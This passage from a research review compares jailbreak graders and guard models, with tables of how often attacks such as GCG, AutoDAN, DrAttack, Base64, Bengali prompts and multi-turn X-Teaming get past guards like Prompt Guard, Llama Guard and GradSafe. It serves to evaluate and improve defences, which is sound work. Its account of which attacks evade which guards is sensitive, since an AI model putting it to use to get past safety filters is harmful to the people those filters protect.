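| StrongReject | Refusals score zero; a language model rates other replies for how convincing and specific they are |
| JADES | A language model splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each |
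| JailMeter | A language model extracts the relevant parts of the reply and judges only those |

The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each reply as a failed, partly successful or successful jailbreak, and the majority label was final. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The second set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes refusals, which leaves the harder cases, and 73 of its replies are labelled as successful jailbreaks.

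Mu used the same language model as judge for all five graders that need one, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less. The comparison is therefore mainly between grading procedures, and a grader's released version may perform differently. Partly successful replies counted as harmful.

JADES came closest to the human labels on JailbreakQR, with 92.3% accuracy and an F1 of 92.5%. StrongReject followed with an F1 of 89.8% and HarmBench with 88.5%, while JailbreakBench came last with 81.2%. The order was broadly the same on JailMeter-Eva, but F1 fell to 89.3% for JADES, 85.0% for StrongReject and 69.6% for JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench's accuracy on that set was still 85.5%, but a grader that called every reply harmless would have reached 78%.

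The published percentages for JailMeter-Eva are precise enough to work out how many replies each grader got wrong.

| Grader | Harmful replies found, of 73 | Harmless replies marked harmful, of 257 | Total marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 77 |
| StrongReject | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85 |

The totals are all fairly close to the 73 from the human labels, so the three graders would give similar success rates, between 23% and 26%. But 30 of the 85 replies that JailbreakBench marked harmful were harmless, and it missed 18 harmful ones. These errors happened to offset each other in this mixture of eight attacks. They might not do so within a single attack family, where evasive replies might produce mostly false positives or disguised answers might produce mostly misses.

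Mu lists consistency across attack families among the study's aims but reports results only for each dataset as a whole. The lower scores on JailMeter-Eva don't show whether results vary by attack family, because the two datasets differ in their attacks, their target models, their labels and whether they include refusals, and any of these could have caused the drop. Publishing the counts in the table above separately for each of the thirteen attack sets would show how consistent the results are, though the estimates would be rough because JailMeter-Eva has only about 40 replies per attack.

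Mu also acknowledges a possible conflict of interest in the data, because one team created both JADES and JailbreakQR, and another created both JailMeter and JailMeter-Eva. A grader and a dataset from the same team may share assumptions about what counts as success. This concern is smaller for JADES because it also led on JailMeter-Eva, ahead of JailMeter itself.

### Repeated verdicts, abstentions and stricter definitions

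A grader can also give different results for the same input. In their study of seven stacked safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed used a StrongReject-style grader at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Across 6,474 pairs of identical calls, the scores differed in 17.6% of pairs, and the verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. The researchers reduced this noise by grading each distinct reply five times and taking the majority.

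Repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias. To check for such a bias, one of the researchers labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample was deliberately hard, with 341 replies on which the five verdicts split, 197 that the grader had declined to judge and only 80 on which it had been unanimous. The automated labels identified 342 of the 494 breaches the researcher found (69% recall), with 85% precision. Even on the unanimous replies, the researcher agreed with the grader only 79% of the time.

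These figures describe the hard sample, and they rest on one person's judgement. When the annotator later relabelled 124 replies, 93% of the labels stayed the same. Replacing the grader's labels with the annotator's wherever both existed raised the attack success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. The grader's errors therefore affected the overall rates much less than you would expect from its 69% recall.

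Abstentions had a larger effect. The grader, itself a safety-trained model, refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and 197 of those came from one attack, a search for fluently written prompts. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted abstentions as harmless, they would have understated that attack's success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards, but not for the guard model, which blocked almost all of these prompts before there was a reply to judge. This would have changed the comparisons between attacks and between safeguards.

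Agreement between the two graders also varied with the test conditions. It was between 78% and 87% in three samples from the main experiment, but fell to 66% on prompts optimised against one safeguard and then tried on another. It was at least 90% on Llama-2, a more resistant target, but nearly all of that model's replies were refusals, which are easy to grade. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.43 to 0.52 for Llama-2. High agreement on a resistant model is therefore little evidence of how well the graders judge the few replies that aren't refusals.

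Graders can also agree on a label that is too broad for the question. In their study of activation-based detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 completions that HarmBench had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%, but even 20% is far below what the HarmBench label suggests. The researchers therefore kept the judge-based results out of their main findings and treated detections as flagged attack prompts, without claiming that each one prevented harm.

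This result seems to conflict with Mu's, in which HarmBench agreed with human labels on 88.3% of JailbreakQR. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of the conflict. Mu's labels counted a partly successful answer as harmful, while Tehabsim and colleagues looked for harm that somebody could act on. The replies also came from different models and attacks. Having the same annotators label both sets of replies under both definitions would show how much the definitions and the replies each contributed.

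### How large a difference the grader can create

A short formula connects the errors to the reported rate. If s is the true share of harmful replies, r is the grader's recall and f is its false-positive rate, the measured share is

m = s × r + (1 − s) × f

The counts for JailMeter-Eva give r = 91.8% and f = 3.9% for JADES, and r = 75.3% and f = 11.7% for JailbreakBench. The table below applies these rates to three hypothetical sets of replies, none of which contain refusals.

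| True harmful share | Measured with JADES | Measured with JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 43.5% |

A grader with constant error rates multiplies the true difference between two attacks or safeguards by r − f, which makes it smaller. The true difference of 45 points between the last two rows becomes about 40 with JADES and 29 with JailbreakBench. Comparing results from different graders is riskier, because at a true share of 5%, the choice of grader alone produces a difference of almost seven points.

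These errors matter less when many replies are plain refusals, since both graders should judge most of those correctly. If 80% of replies were refusals and the grader made no mistakes on them, an 11.7% false-positive rate on the rest would add at most 2.3 percentage points to the overall success rate.

If a grader's error rates vary by attack family, two families can appear to have different success rates when they don't. Suppose a fifth of the replies are harmful in each of two families, and the grader has the same recall on both. If its false-positive rate is 4% on one family and 12% on the other, the second will appear 6.4 percentage points more successful. Testing more prompts would only make this false difference look more certain.

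Within one study that uses a reasonably good content grader, differences of up to about ten points could therefore come from the grader, unless somebody has checked its errors for each attack family. That could explain the gap between DrAttack and GCG against Llama-3, but not the gap between AutoDAN and X-Teaming or the drop from 74% to 3% that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured when they added a guard model. Differences between studies can be much larger if one counts missing refusals and the other counts harmful content, because the same replies to a Base64 attack can score 94% or 3% depending on which is counted.

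## Thirteen guardrails against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues also repeated the nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13b-v1.5 with guardrails, their term for safeguards outside the model. They tested thirteen configurations, some of which used the same guard once on the prompt and once on the answer. The pass rate of a guard that reads only the prompt doesn't depend on a grader, because the guard either flags the prompt or doesn't.

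### How each guard reaches a verdict

From the probability p that a language model gives each of a prompt's n tokens, a perplexity filter computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

and blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so the filter should catch many of them and miss attacks in fluent language. Bengali is harder to predict, because a model that saw little Bengali in training might find any Bengali text improbable.

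SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and sends them all to the protected model. If most of the replies are refusals, the user gets a refusal. An optimised suffix often stops working when a few of its characters change, but a role-play story keeps its meaning. SmoothLLM, too, should therefore help mainly against GCG.

GradSafe looks at how the protected model would have to change in order to comply. It pairs the prompt with a fixed agreeable reply, such as "Sure", and computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would make that reply more or less likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of weights. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, write the score as an average of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

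score = (1/m) × Σ cos(gⱼ, rⱼ)

Here m is the number of selected groups of weights, gⱼ is the prompt's gradient in group j, and rⱼ is the average gradient of known harmful prompts in that group. GradSafe flags a prompt that scores above 0.25.

GradientCuff also uses the protected model. It samples several replies and blocks the prompt if most are refusals. Otherwise, it slightly alters the model's numerical representation of the prompt and blocks the prompt if the model's tendency to refuse changes sharply. Both gradient methods should miss attacks that the protected model doesn't associate with harm, such as a request in a language that its safety training barely covered.

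Prompt Guard is a text classifier with 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Meta trained it to recognise the typical wording of attacks rather than dangerous subjects, so it should do well on role-play prompts that have circulated online and badly on harmful questions that have been translated. Requests split into harmless-looking parts should also get past it.

Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a full language model. It receives the conversation with a list of forbidden subjects and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". Because it judges content, it should handle plain harmful requests better than Prompt Guard, but a prompt that disguises its subject may still get past it.

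WildGuard is a guard model that separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Its training data includes jailbreaks as well as plain requests, so it should miss fewer role-play attacks.

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which should help it work out what a disguised prompt is asking for. Xin and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. The best detector in their comparison tended to be OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and they suggest that reasoning helps to identify disguised harmful content.

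### Predictions and pass rates

As its design suggests, the perplexity filter flagged only GCG and missed the other attacks, including the Bengali prompts. Lowering its threshold would do little to fix this, because the filter would start to block ordinary prompts with unusual wording before it caught a fluent attack.

Prompt Guard and GradSafe had very different results on three of the attacks against Llama-3.

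| Attack | Prompt Guard's pass rate | GradSafe's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 0% | about 60% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 94% | about 42% |
| MultiJail (request in Bengali) | 100% | about 91% |

Prompt Guard's results match the predictions closely. Its training data may have included public jailbreak collections. If so, the 0% for in-the-wild prompts measures recognition of familiar prompts and is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones of the same type.

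The prediction for GradSafe was only partly right. GradSafe missed most Bengali prompts, as expected, but it flagged more than half of the DrAttack prompts, whose disguise should have changed the gradients. It also missed most in-the-wild prompts, although many of these state the harmful request openly somewhere in a long text. Xin and colleagues found that GradSafe underperformed in nearly half of their cases, which they attribute to its dependence on a particular format, a meaningful question paired with a reply that begins with "Sure". A long role-play prompt with its own rules about how to answer doesn't fit that format well.

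GradSafe let through only about 4% of AutoDAN prompts but about 77% of GCG prompts. The AutoDAN result is probably based on less varied prompts than a sample of 100 suggests. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) observes that AutoDAN prompts may look distinct but keep conveying the same role-play instruction. A detector that recognises one is likely to recognise most of the others.

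X-Teaming got past nearly all thirteen guard configurations. An input guard has little to detect when each message looks harmless, and an adaptive attacker can rephrase any message that draws a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that even guards that could read the whole conversation were highly vulnerable.

### The same guard on inputs and outputs

A guard sees different evidence when it reads the answer instead of the prompt, but part of the difference between its input and output scores comes from how Wang and colleagues calculate them.

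Attack success rate is a fairer measure than pass rate for comparing input and output guards, because it counts the same thing in both positions. A guard that never flags anything would have a pass rate of 100% on the input side. On the output side, where only missed harmful answers count, its pass rate would equal the unguarded model's attack success rate, which averages 23.7% for Llama-3 and 62.3% for Vicuna over the nine attacks. Judged by pass rate, a useless output guard on Llama-3 would therefore seem much better than Prompt Guard, which passed about 60% of attacks on average at the input.

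Chang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking only at prompts that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a model with weak safety training. For each guard, they recorded how many of these prompts it missed and how many of the answers to those missed prompts it caught.

| Guard | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged, among missed prompts | Flagged at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
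| OpenAI Moderation | 43.8% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.2% | 13.7% | 64.8% |

OpenAI Moderation is a classifier service for harmful content. Checking the answer added surprisingly little to detection rates, 1.7 percentage points for OpenAI Moderation and 5.6 for Llama Guard 4. StrongReject rated the answers harmful, so model refusals don't explain the small gains.

The 13.7% figure may understate the share of harmful answers that Llama Guard 4 catches in general, because the test excluded answers to prompts it had already flagged, which were probably the easier ones. If a guard doesn't classify a subject as forbidden, it will tend to miss both the question and the answer. The grader's definition of harm may also be broader than the guard's.

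### When a flag prevents nothing

Blocking more attacks doesn't necessarily reduce the number of harmful answers, because the guard may be blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Min and colleagues show this unusually clearly. They tested whether guardrails still work under homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on encrypted text without being able to read it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and six of Wang and colleagues' nine attacks, with the same numbers of prompts.

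The encrypted guards made the same decision as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so the results also serve as a retest of the ordinary guards. GradSafe's pass rates were within one percentage point of those in the earlier review for every attack except ActorAttack, as expected with the same prompts, model and threshold. ActorAttack consists of several messages, so a difference in how each team presented the conversation to GradSafe might explain the exception.

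The attack success rates were less consistent, even with no guard. In-the-wild prompts succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% in the review, and Bengali prompts 9.5%, compared with 4.4%. ActorAttack succeeded less often than in the review, at 16.3% compared with 22.7%. Min and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as the judge instead of GPT-4o and limited answers to 200 tokens, and either change could have affected the rates.

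Llama Guard 3, a later version than the one in the review, was the strongest of their three guards.

| Attack | Pass rate | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 33.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| GCG | 3.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| AutoDAN | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| DrAttack | 39.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| MultiJail | 37.1% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| ActorAttack | 98.5% | 16.3% | 16.2% |

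The change on the Bengali prompts is small compared with the gap on GCG. The guard flagged 198 of the 315 prompts, but harmful answers fell only from 30 to 25. Llama-3 would have refused the other 193 flagged prompts or answered them without serious harm.

JBShield, the third guard in the test alongside Llama Guard and GradSafe, compares the protected model's activations at the last token of the prompt with two learned directions. One represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the other the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if the activations match both directions. Each guard's detections across all six attacks can be counted from the published percentages.

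| Guard | Attacks flagged, of 2,215 | Harmful answers prevented, of 297 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 1,805 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1,108 | 70 | 33 |
| GradSafe | 607 | 3 | 3 |
| JBShield | 190 | 0 | 1 |

GradSafe flagged more than a quarter of the attacks and prevented three harmful answers. JBShield flagged 190 attacks and prevented none. Chance can't easily explain why they prevented so few. GradSafe flagged 58 of the 100 DrAttack prompts but none of the 11 that led to harmful answers. If it had flagged 58 prompts at random, the probability of missing all 11 would be about 3 in 100,000.

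A plausible explanation is that these two guards depend on the protected model's reaction to the prompt. When the model represents a prompt as harmful, it tends to refuse and the guard tends to flag the prompt, so a disguise that keeps the model from recognising the harm defeats both. Llama Guard is a separate model and has a better chance of catching what Llama-3 misses, but even it stopped fewer than a quarter of the harmful answers while flagging half of the attacks.

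The judge may have mislabelled some of the 297 answers, and the counts for individual attacks are small. But Xin and colleagues found a related pattern with different guards. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B resisted most of the attacks in their study, but when a jailbreak succeeded, the prompt and answer tended to be harder for filters to detect. A guard's average detection rate may not apply to the attacks that defeat a resistant model, because those attacks are a selected group.

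The same detection rate prevents far more harm when the model is easier to jailbreak. Prompt Guard flagged all 1,000 in-the-wild prompts. Without a guard, 78 of them would have produced harmful answers from Llama-3 and 474 from Vicuna. JBShield flagged 28 of the GCG prompts on Llama-3 but stopped no successful attacks. On Vicuna, only 11 of 100 GCG attempts failed, so any guard that flags 28 of those prompts must stop at least 17 successful attacks.

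The average across attacks depends on how they are weighted. Llama Guard 3's average pass rate is 38.7% if each attack counts equally, but it passed 50% of all the prompts. The difference comes mostly from ActorAttack, which is one of six attacks but supplied 600 of the 2,215 prompts. Neither average estimates the share of attack prompts a deployed guard would pass, since real attackers don't choose their methods in either proportion.

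### False positives and the composite score

Some of the review's guards also blocked many harmless requests. The false-positive rate reached 22.1% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that may sound harmful, much like a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

The guards that Min and colleagues tested had much lower false-positive rates. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.4% of 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. GradSafe and JBShield flagged almost no harmless prompts, but they also missed most attacks. Min and colleagues point out that these two guards have low false-positive rates because their rules are permissive, not because they are better guards. JBShield raised only one false alarm in 1,805 prompts, so its thresholds could be lowered, but how many more attacks it would then catch has not been measured.

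Wang and colleagues combine security, efficiency and utility into a single score. Prompt Guard ranks first, even though it lets through about 60% of attacks on average. It is small and fast, so its efficiency can make up for its weak security. A simplified example with invented scores and equal weights shows how this happens, with security defined as one minus the share of attacks let through.

| Option | Security | Efficiency | Utility | Average |
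|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but fast guard | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Strong but slow guard | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| No guard | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The weak guard ranks first although it lets through six times as many attacks as the strong one. Using no guard scores 0.67, because it adds no delay and blocks no harmless requests. A guard with 0.70 for security, 0.40 for efficiency and 0.80 for utility would score lower overall, at 0.63.

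Such a ranking can suit a developer who needs a cheap first check and has other safeguards behind it. It is a poor basis for choosing the only guard on a model that can give dangerous help. A developer making that choice would do better to set a maximum attack success rate and false-positive rate, discard the guards that exceed either, and compare the cost of the rest.

### Why the same guard gets different figures

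Chang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4 against ten attacks, using 160 prompts for most attacks. The table below shows pass rates, converted from the detection rates they reported. For the last five attacks, an algorithm or attacker model had adapted the prompts to the target model, Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
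| WildJailbreak (varied jailbreak prompts) | 56.2% | 50.8% | 46.0% |
| AIM (role-play template) | 0% | 44.8% | 51.0% |
| DevMode (role-play template) | 0% | 59.6% | 35.2% |
| Base64 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Base64 with other techniques | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 49.4% | 27.5% |
| GCG | 40.0% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| GPTFuzz (an earlier version of LLM-Fuzzer) | 0% | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| TAP | 66.9% | 61.2% | 44.4% |
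| PAIR | 66.9% | 50.6% | 38.1% |

Prompt Guard checked only the prompt. An attack counted as passing the other two only if they flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. This gave them a second chance to catch each attack, although most of their detections came from the prompt.

A guard's result can depend heavily on the prompt set. Prompt Guard let through none of the in-the-wild prompts in Wang and colleagues' review, but it let through 56.2% of WildJailbreak, which Chang and colleagues also describe as naturally occurring jailbreaks. The review's prompts came from a public collection called *Do Anything Now*, as did the AIM and DevMode templates, and Prompt Guard caught every prompt that used those templates. So the two studies agree on prompts from that source and differ only when the source changes. The label "in-the-wild" describes how researchers obtained the prompts, so two sets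 that share it may not be similar.

Adapting an attack to a different model also changes the prompts. Prompt Guard passed 40.0% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna and 81.9% of those made for ChatGLM3-6B. In both tests, Chang and colleagues used the same classifier at the same default setting and started from the same 160 harmful instructions, changing only the model that the algorithm optimised against. A pass rate for GCG prompts therefore needs to be reported with the name of that model, even when the guard never interacts with it.

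The name "Llama Guard" also covers several models, which complicates the comparison. The review used the original, built on Llama-2-7B. Min and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), and Chang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). Llama Guard 3 let through 3% of GCG prompts and Llama Guard 4 let through 23.8%. The harmful requests and the models under attack also differed, and either could account for the gap, so these results don't show that the newer model is worse. Running all three versions on the same prompts would isolate the effect of the version.

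Detection rates also depend on the threshold. Min and colleagues' Llama Guard blocks a prompt when the model gives the word "unsafe" a higher score than "safe", which is a natural default but isn't tuned to a target false-positive rate. Chang and colleagues also ran the existing guards at their default settings, which produced false-positive rates on 1,000 harmless prompts of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation. With a lower threshold, Llama Guard 4 could flag more attacks before it caused as many false alarms as the other two, so the default comparison understates how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts.

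Evaluators also have to decide which Prompt Guard labels count as a flag. It has separate labels for jailbreaks and for injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page. Counting both produces more detections and more false alarms than counting only jailbreaks. This might help explain why Xin and colleagues found that Prompt Guard tends to overestimate harmfulness, whereas Chang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of only 0.6%. Another possible reason is that Chang and colleagues' harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them as ordinary instructions, and 100 of them were role-play versions, whereas OR-Bench deliberately uses harmless prompts that seem suspicious.

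Llama Guard 4's perfect result on Base64 may have a similar weakness. The guard may have decoded the requests and recognised their content, or it may flag encoded text regardless of content. Chang and colleagues describe no encoded requests among their harmless prompts, so the 0.1% false-positive rate doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the guard on harmless questions in Base64 would distinguish them.

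Chang and colleagues' own system, GuardrailAgent, let through only 6.9% of attacks on Vicuna, averaged over the nine attacks other than WildJailbreak. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. If it misses a jailbreak prompt but catches the model's answer, it adds the prompt to its collection. Its false-positive rate was 1.6%, and checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average.

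The comparison with the other guards favours GuardrailAgent because its collection already covered much of the test. The collection included *Do Anything Now*, the source of AIM and DevMode, and prompts made with GCG and PAIR. The paper summaries covered AutoDAN and TAP. When Chang and colleagues started the system with no outside knowledge and let it learn only from its own misses, its detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. This is stronger evidence that the system can adapt, though it improved much less on TAP and PAIR than on attacks with fixed templates. TAP and PAIR rewrite each request separately, so their prompts have less in common for the system to learn.

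### Guards that newer versions have replaced

Several of the guards in the review are no longer their developers' latest versions. Meta has followed the original Llama Guard with Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and Prompt Guard with Prompt Guard 2, so the review's figures for the two original models describe guards that a developer would have little reason to choose today. WildGuard dates from 2024 and GuardReasoner from January 2025, so neither was trained on attacks published since.

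Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM and the gradient methods are procedures that a developer can apply to a newer model, so it makes less sense to speak of replacing them. But their old pass rates don't carry over to the newer model. GradSafe has to select its weights and reference gradients again for each protected model, and a perplexity filter needs a new threshold if the language model that scores the text changes.

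Researchers still use the older guards as baselines. *SelfGrader* (2026) proposes a new detector and compares it with the perplexity filter, GradSafe, GradientCuff, Prompt Guard, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. Reusing the same baselines makes results easier to compare across papers, but a new detector can beat a guard's original release without beating its current version.

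## Current guard models on openly harmful text and on unfamiliar data

Guard models differ widely in how much harmful text they catch, even when nobody has disguised it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, compared 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts. The best guard flagged 84% of the harmful texts and the worst flagged 16%.

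### Fourteen guards on 79,331 texts

The texts came from four public datasets.

| Source | Content | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Naturally occurring text with toxicity scores | 31,583 | 35,938 |
| BeaverTails | Texts that people labelled by type of harm | 11,553 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | Requests that a model should refuse | 154 | 0 |
| HarmBench | Requests that a model should refuse | 103 | 0 |

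Harsh and colleagues kept only texts that fit eight categories based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The categories are violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. They removed cybercrime, terrorism and weapons, so the benchmark leaves out some of the subjects where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

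The table shows each guard's recall overall and in three of the categories. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positives | Violence | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 46% | 98.0% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 31% | 95.6% | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% | 96.9% | 56.0% | 57.7% |
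| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 31% | 98.9% | 43.1% | 67.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 25% | 90.1% | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 24% | 91.3% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 24% | 84.1% | 76.6% | 23.8% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60.3% | 36% | 18.6% | 92.3% | 44.2% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 58.7% | 54% | 40.1% | 82.6% | 44.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 22% | 87.7% | 18.9% | 50.7% |
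| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% | 69.7% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% | 80.7% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 7% | 36.5% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 15.8% | 10% | 3.6% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

The two largest guards, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed 67% and 75% of the harmful texts. But RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of those texts, so overall recall mostly measures how a guard handles offensive writing. Llama Guard flagged 92% of the HarmBench requests and 93% of the StrongREJECT requests, but only 22% of the harmful texts from RealToxicityPrompts. The corresponding figures for GPT-OSS Safeguard were 81%, 83% and 20%.

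Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, has the opposite weakness. It led on RealToxicityPrompts but missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT requests, while the next five guards in the table caught all of them. A developer worried about dangerous requests could easily choose the wrong guard by relying on the overall ranking.

### How the labels affect the ranking

The harm labels for the RealToxicityPrompts texts are based on scores from an automated service, Perspective API, rather than on human annotation. The service had scored the opening (the prompt) and the continuation of each text on several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores for each kind and labelled the text harmful if the highest average was above 0.5. They say they tested only the prompts, so a label may depend partly on a continuation that the guard was not given.

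About 56% of the texts scored close to that cut-off, between 0.4 and 0.6, and raising it to 0.6 would relabel 17,994 of the 31,583 harmful texts as harmless. All the harmless texts in the benchmark come from this source, and more than half of them scored above 0.4. The false-positive rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be on clearly innocent text.

Harsh and colleagues also published results for other cut-offs, which allow a rough check of whether borderline labels explain these errors. At 0.3, only the 7,479 lowest-scoring texts count as harmless. The figures imply that Qwen Guard flagged about 25% of these and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety about 9%, so borderline labels explain only part of Qwen Guard's high false-positive rate. They also don't fully explain Llama Guard's low recall, since the model still missed half of the harmful texts at a cut-off of 0.7.

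Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harmful text worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a particular product, but a guard that flagged everything would rank first by recall alone. Even its F1 on this benchmark would be 70.7%, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards. Nemotron Safety ranks first and Qwen Guard fifth by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect decisions on both harmful and harmless texts.

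The size of Qwen Guard's lead also depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The guard labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8%, while precision rose enough to imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. GPT-OSS Safeguard has about the same false-positive rate, so this setting allows a fair comparison. Qwen Guard's lead in recall was then 22 percentage points instead of 59.

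### Size and recall

The comparison doesn't show that small guards are better. The correlation Harsh and colleagues calculated between size and recall is weakly positive (r = 0.21, p = 0.48), although they describe it as inverse. With only 14 guards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, which is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

The guards also differ in training data, hazard lists and the way Harsh and colleagues ran them. GuardReasoner, for instance, received a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word verdict instead of its usual reasoning. Comparing guards from one family is a fairer test of size. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives average F1 scores on English prompts of 88.1% for the 0.6B guard, 89.3% for the 4B version and 90.0% for the 8B version. The 8B guard is about 13 times larger than the 0.6B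 guard but scored only about two points higher.

### A benchmark that counts both kinds of error

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) reports average F1, recall and specificity (the share of harmless prompts that a guard allows). Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the Nemotron guards in the test. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published its prompts, so others can repeat the test. The partnership is still a reason to want a replication by someone with no stake in the results.

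Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three datasets. WildGuardTest has 1,699 synthetic and human-written prompts, and ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts that people sent to a public chatbot. XSTest has 450 handwritten prompts, of which 250 are harmless but contain words that often appear in dangerous requests. Many of the harmless prompts here are ordinary messages to a chatbot, unlike those in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, so they are a better test of false refusals.

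Average F1 gives the three datasets equal weight, but it also depends on how common harmful prompts are in each. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 89% on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are harmful, but only about 56% on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. Recall and specificity don't depend on the share of harmful prompts, so they are more useful for predicting how a guard would behave on other traffic.

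Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best, because a children's service and a creative writing tool can tolerate different errors. One of the datasets, WildGuardTest, may also favour WildGuard, since the Allen Institute for AI created both.

### When the guard and the test use different hazard lists

A guard can follow its own rules and still seem to miss harmful text if a benchmark labels as harmful something those rules permit. This policy mismatch also occurs when the guard's rules prohibit text that the benchmark labels as safe.

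Two of the policies that Artificial Analysis published differ in scope. NVIDIA's list for Nemotron Safety Guard has 23 categories, including profanity, sexual content and unauthorized advice. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for GPT-OSS Safeguard is narrower. It covers nine areas, such as violence, weapons, crime and hacking, and explicitly allows general knowledge, fiction and romance between consenting adults. The two policies give different results for each of three invented messages when applied literally.

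| Message | NVIDIA's list | Narrower policy |
|---|---|---|
| "This damn printer has jammed again." | Unsafe (profanity) | Safe |
| "Write a steamy love scene for my novel about a married couple." | Unsafe (sexual content) | Safe |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | Unsafe (unauthorized advice) | Safe |

A guard that applies its own policy correctly can still score badly on a benchmark labelled under a different policy. On these messages, a guard that followed the narrower policy would have a recall of 0% if the labels came from NVIDIA's list, and a guard that followed NVIDIA's list would have a false-positive rate of 100% if the labels came from the narrower policy.

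For a guard that flags only what its own list forbids, the effect on recall is

measured recall = share of the benchmark's harmful texts that the list covers × recall on those texts

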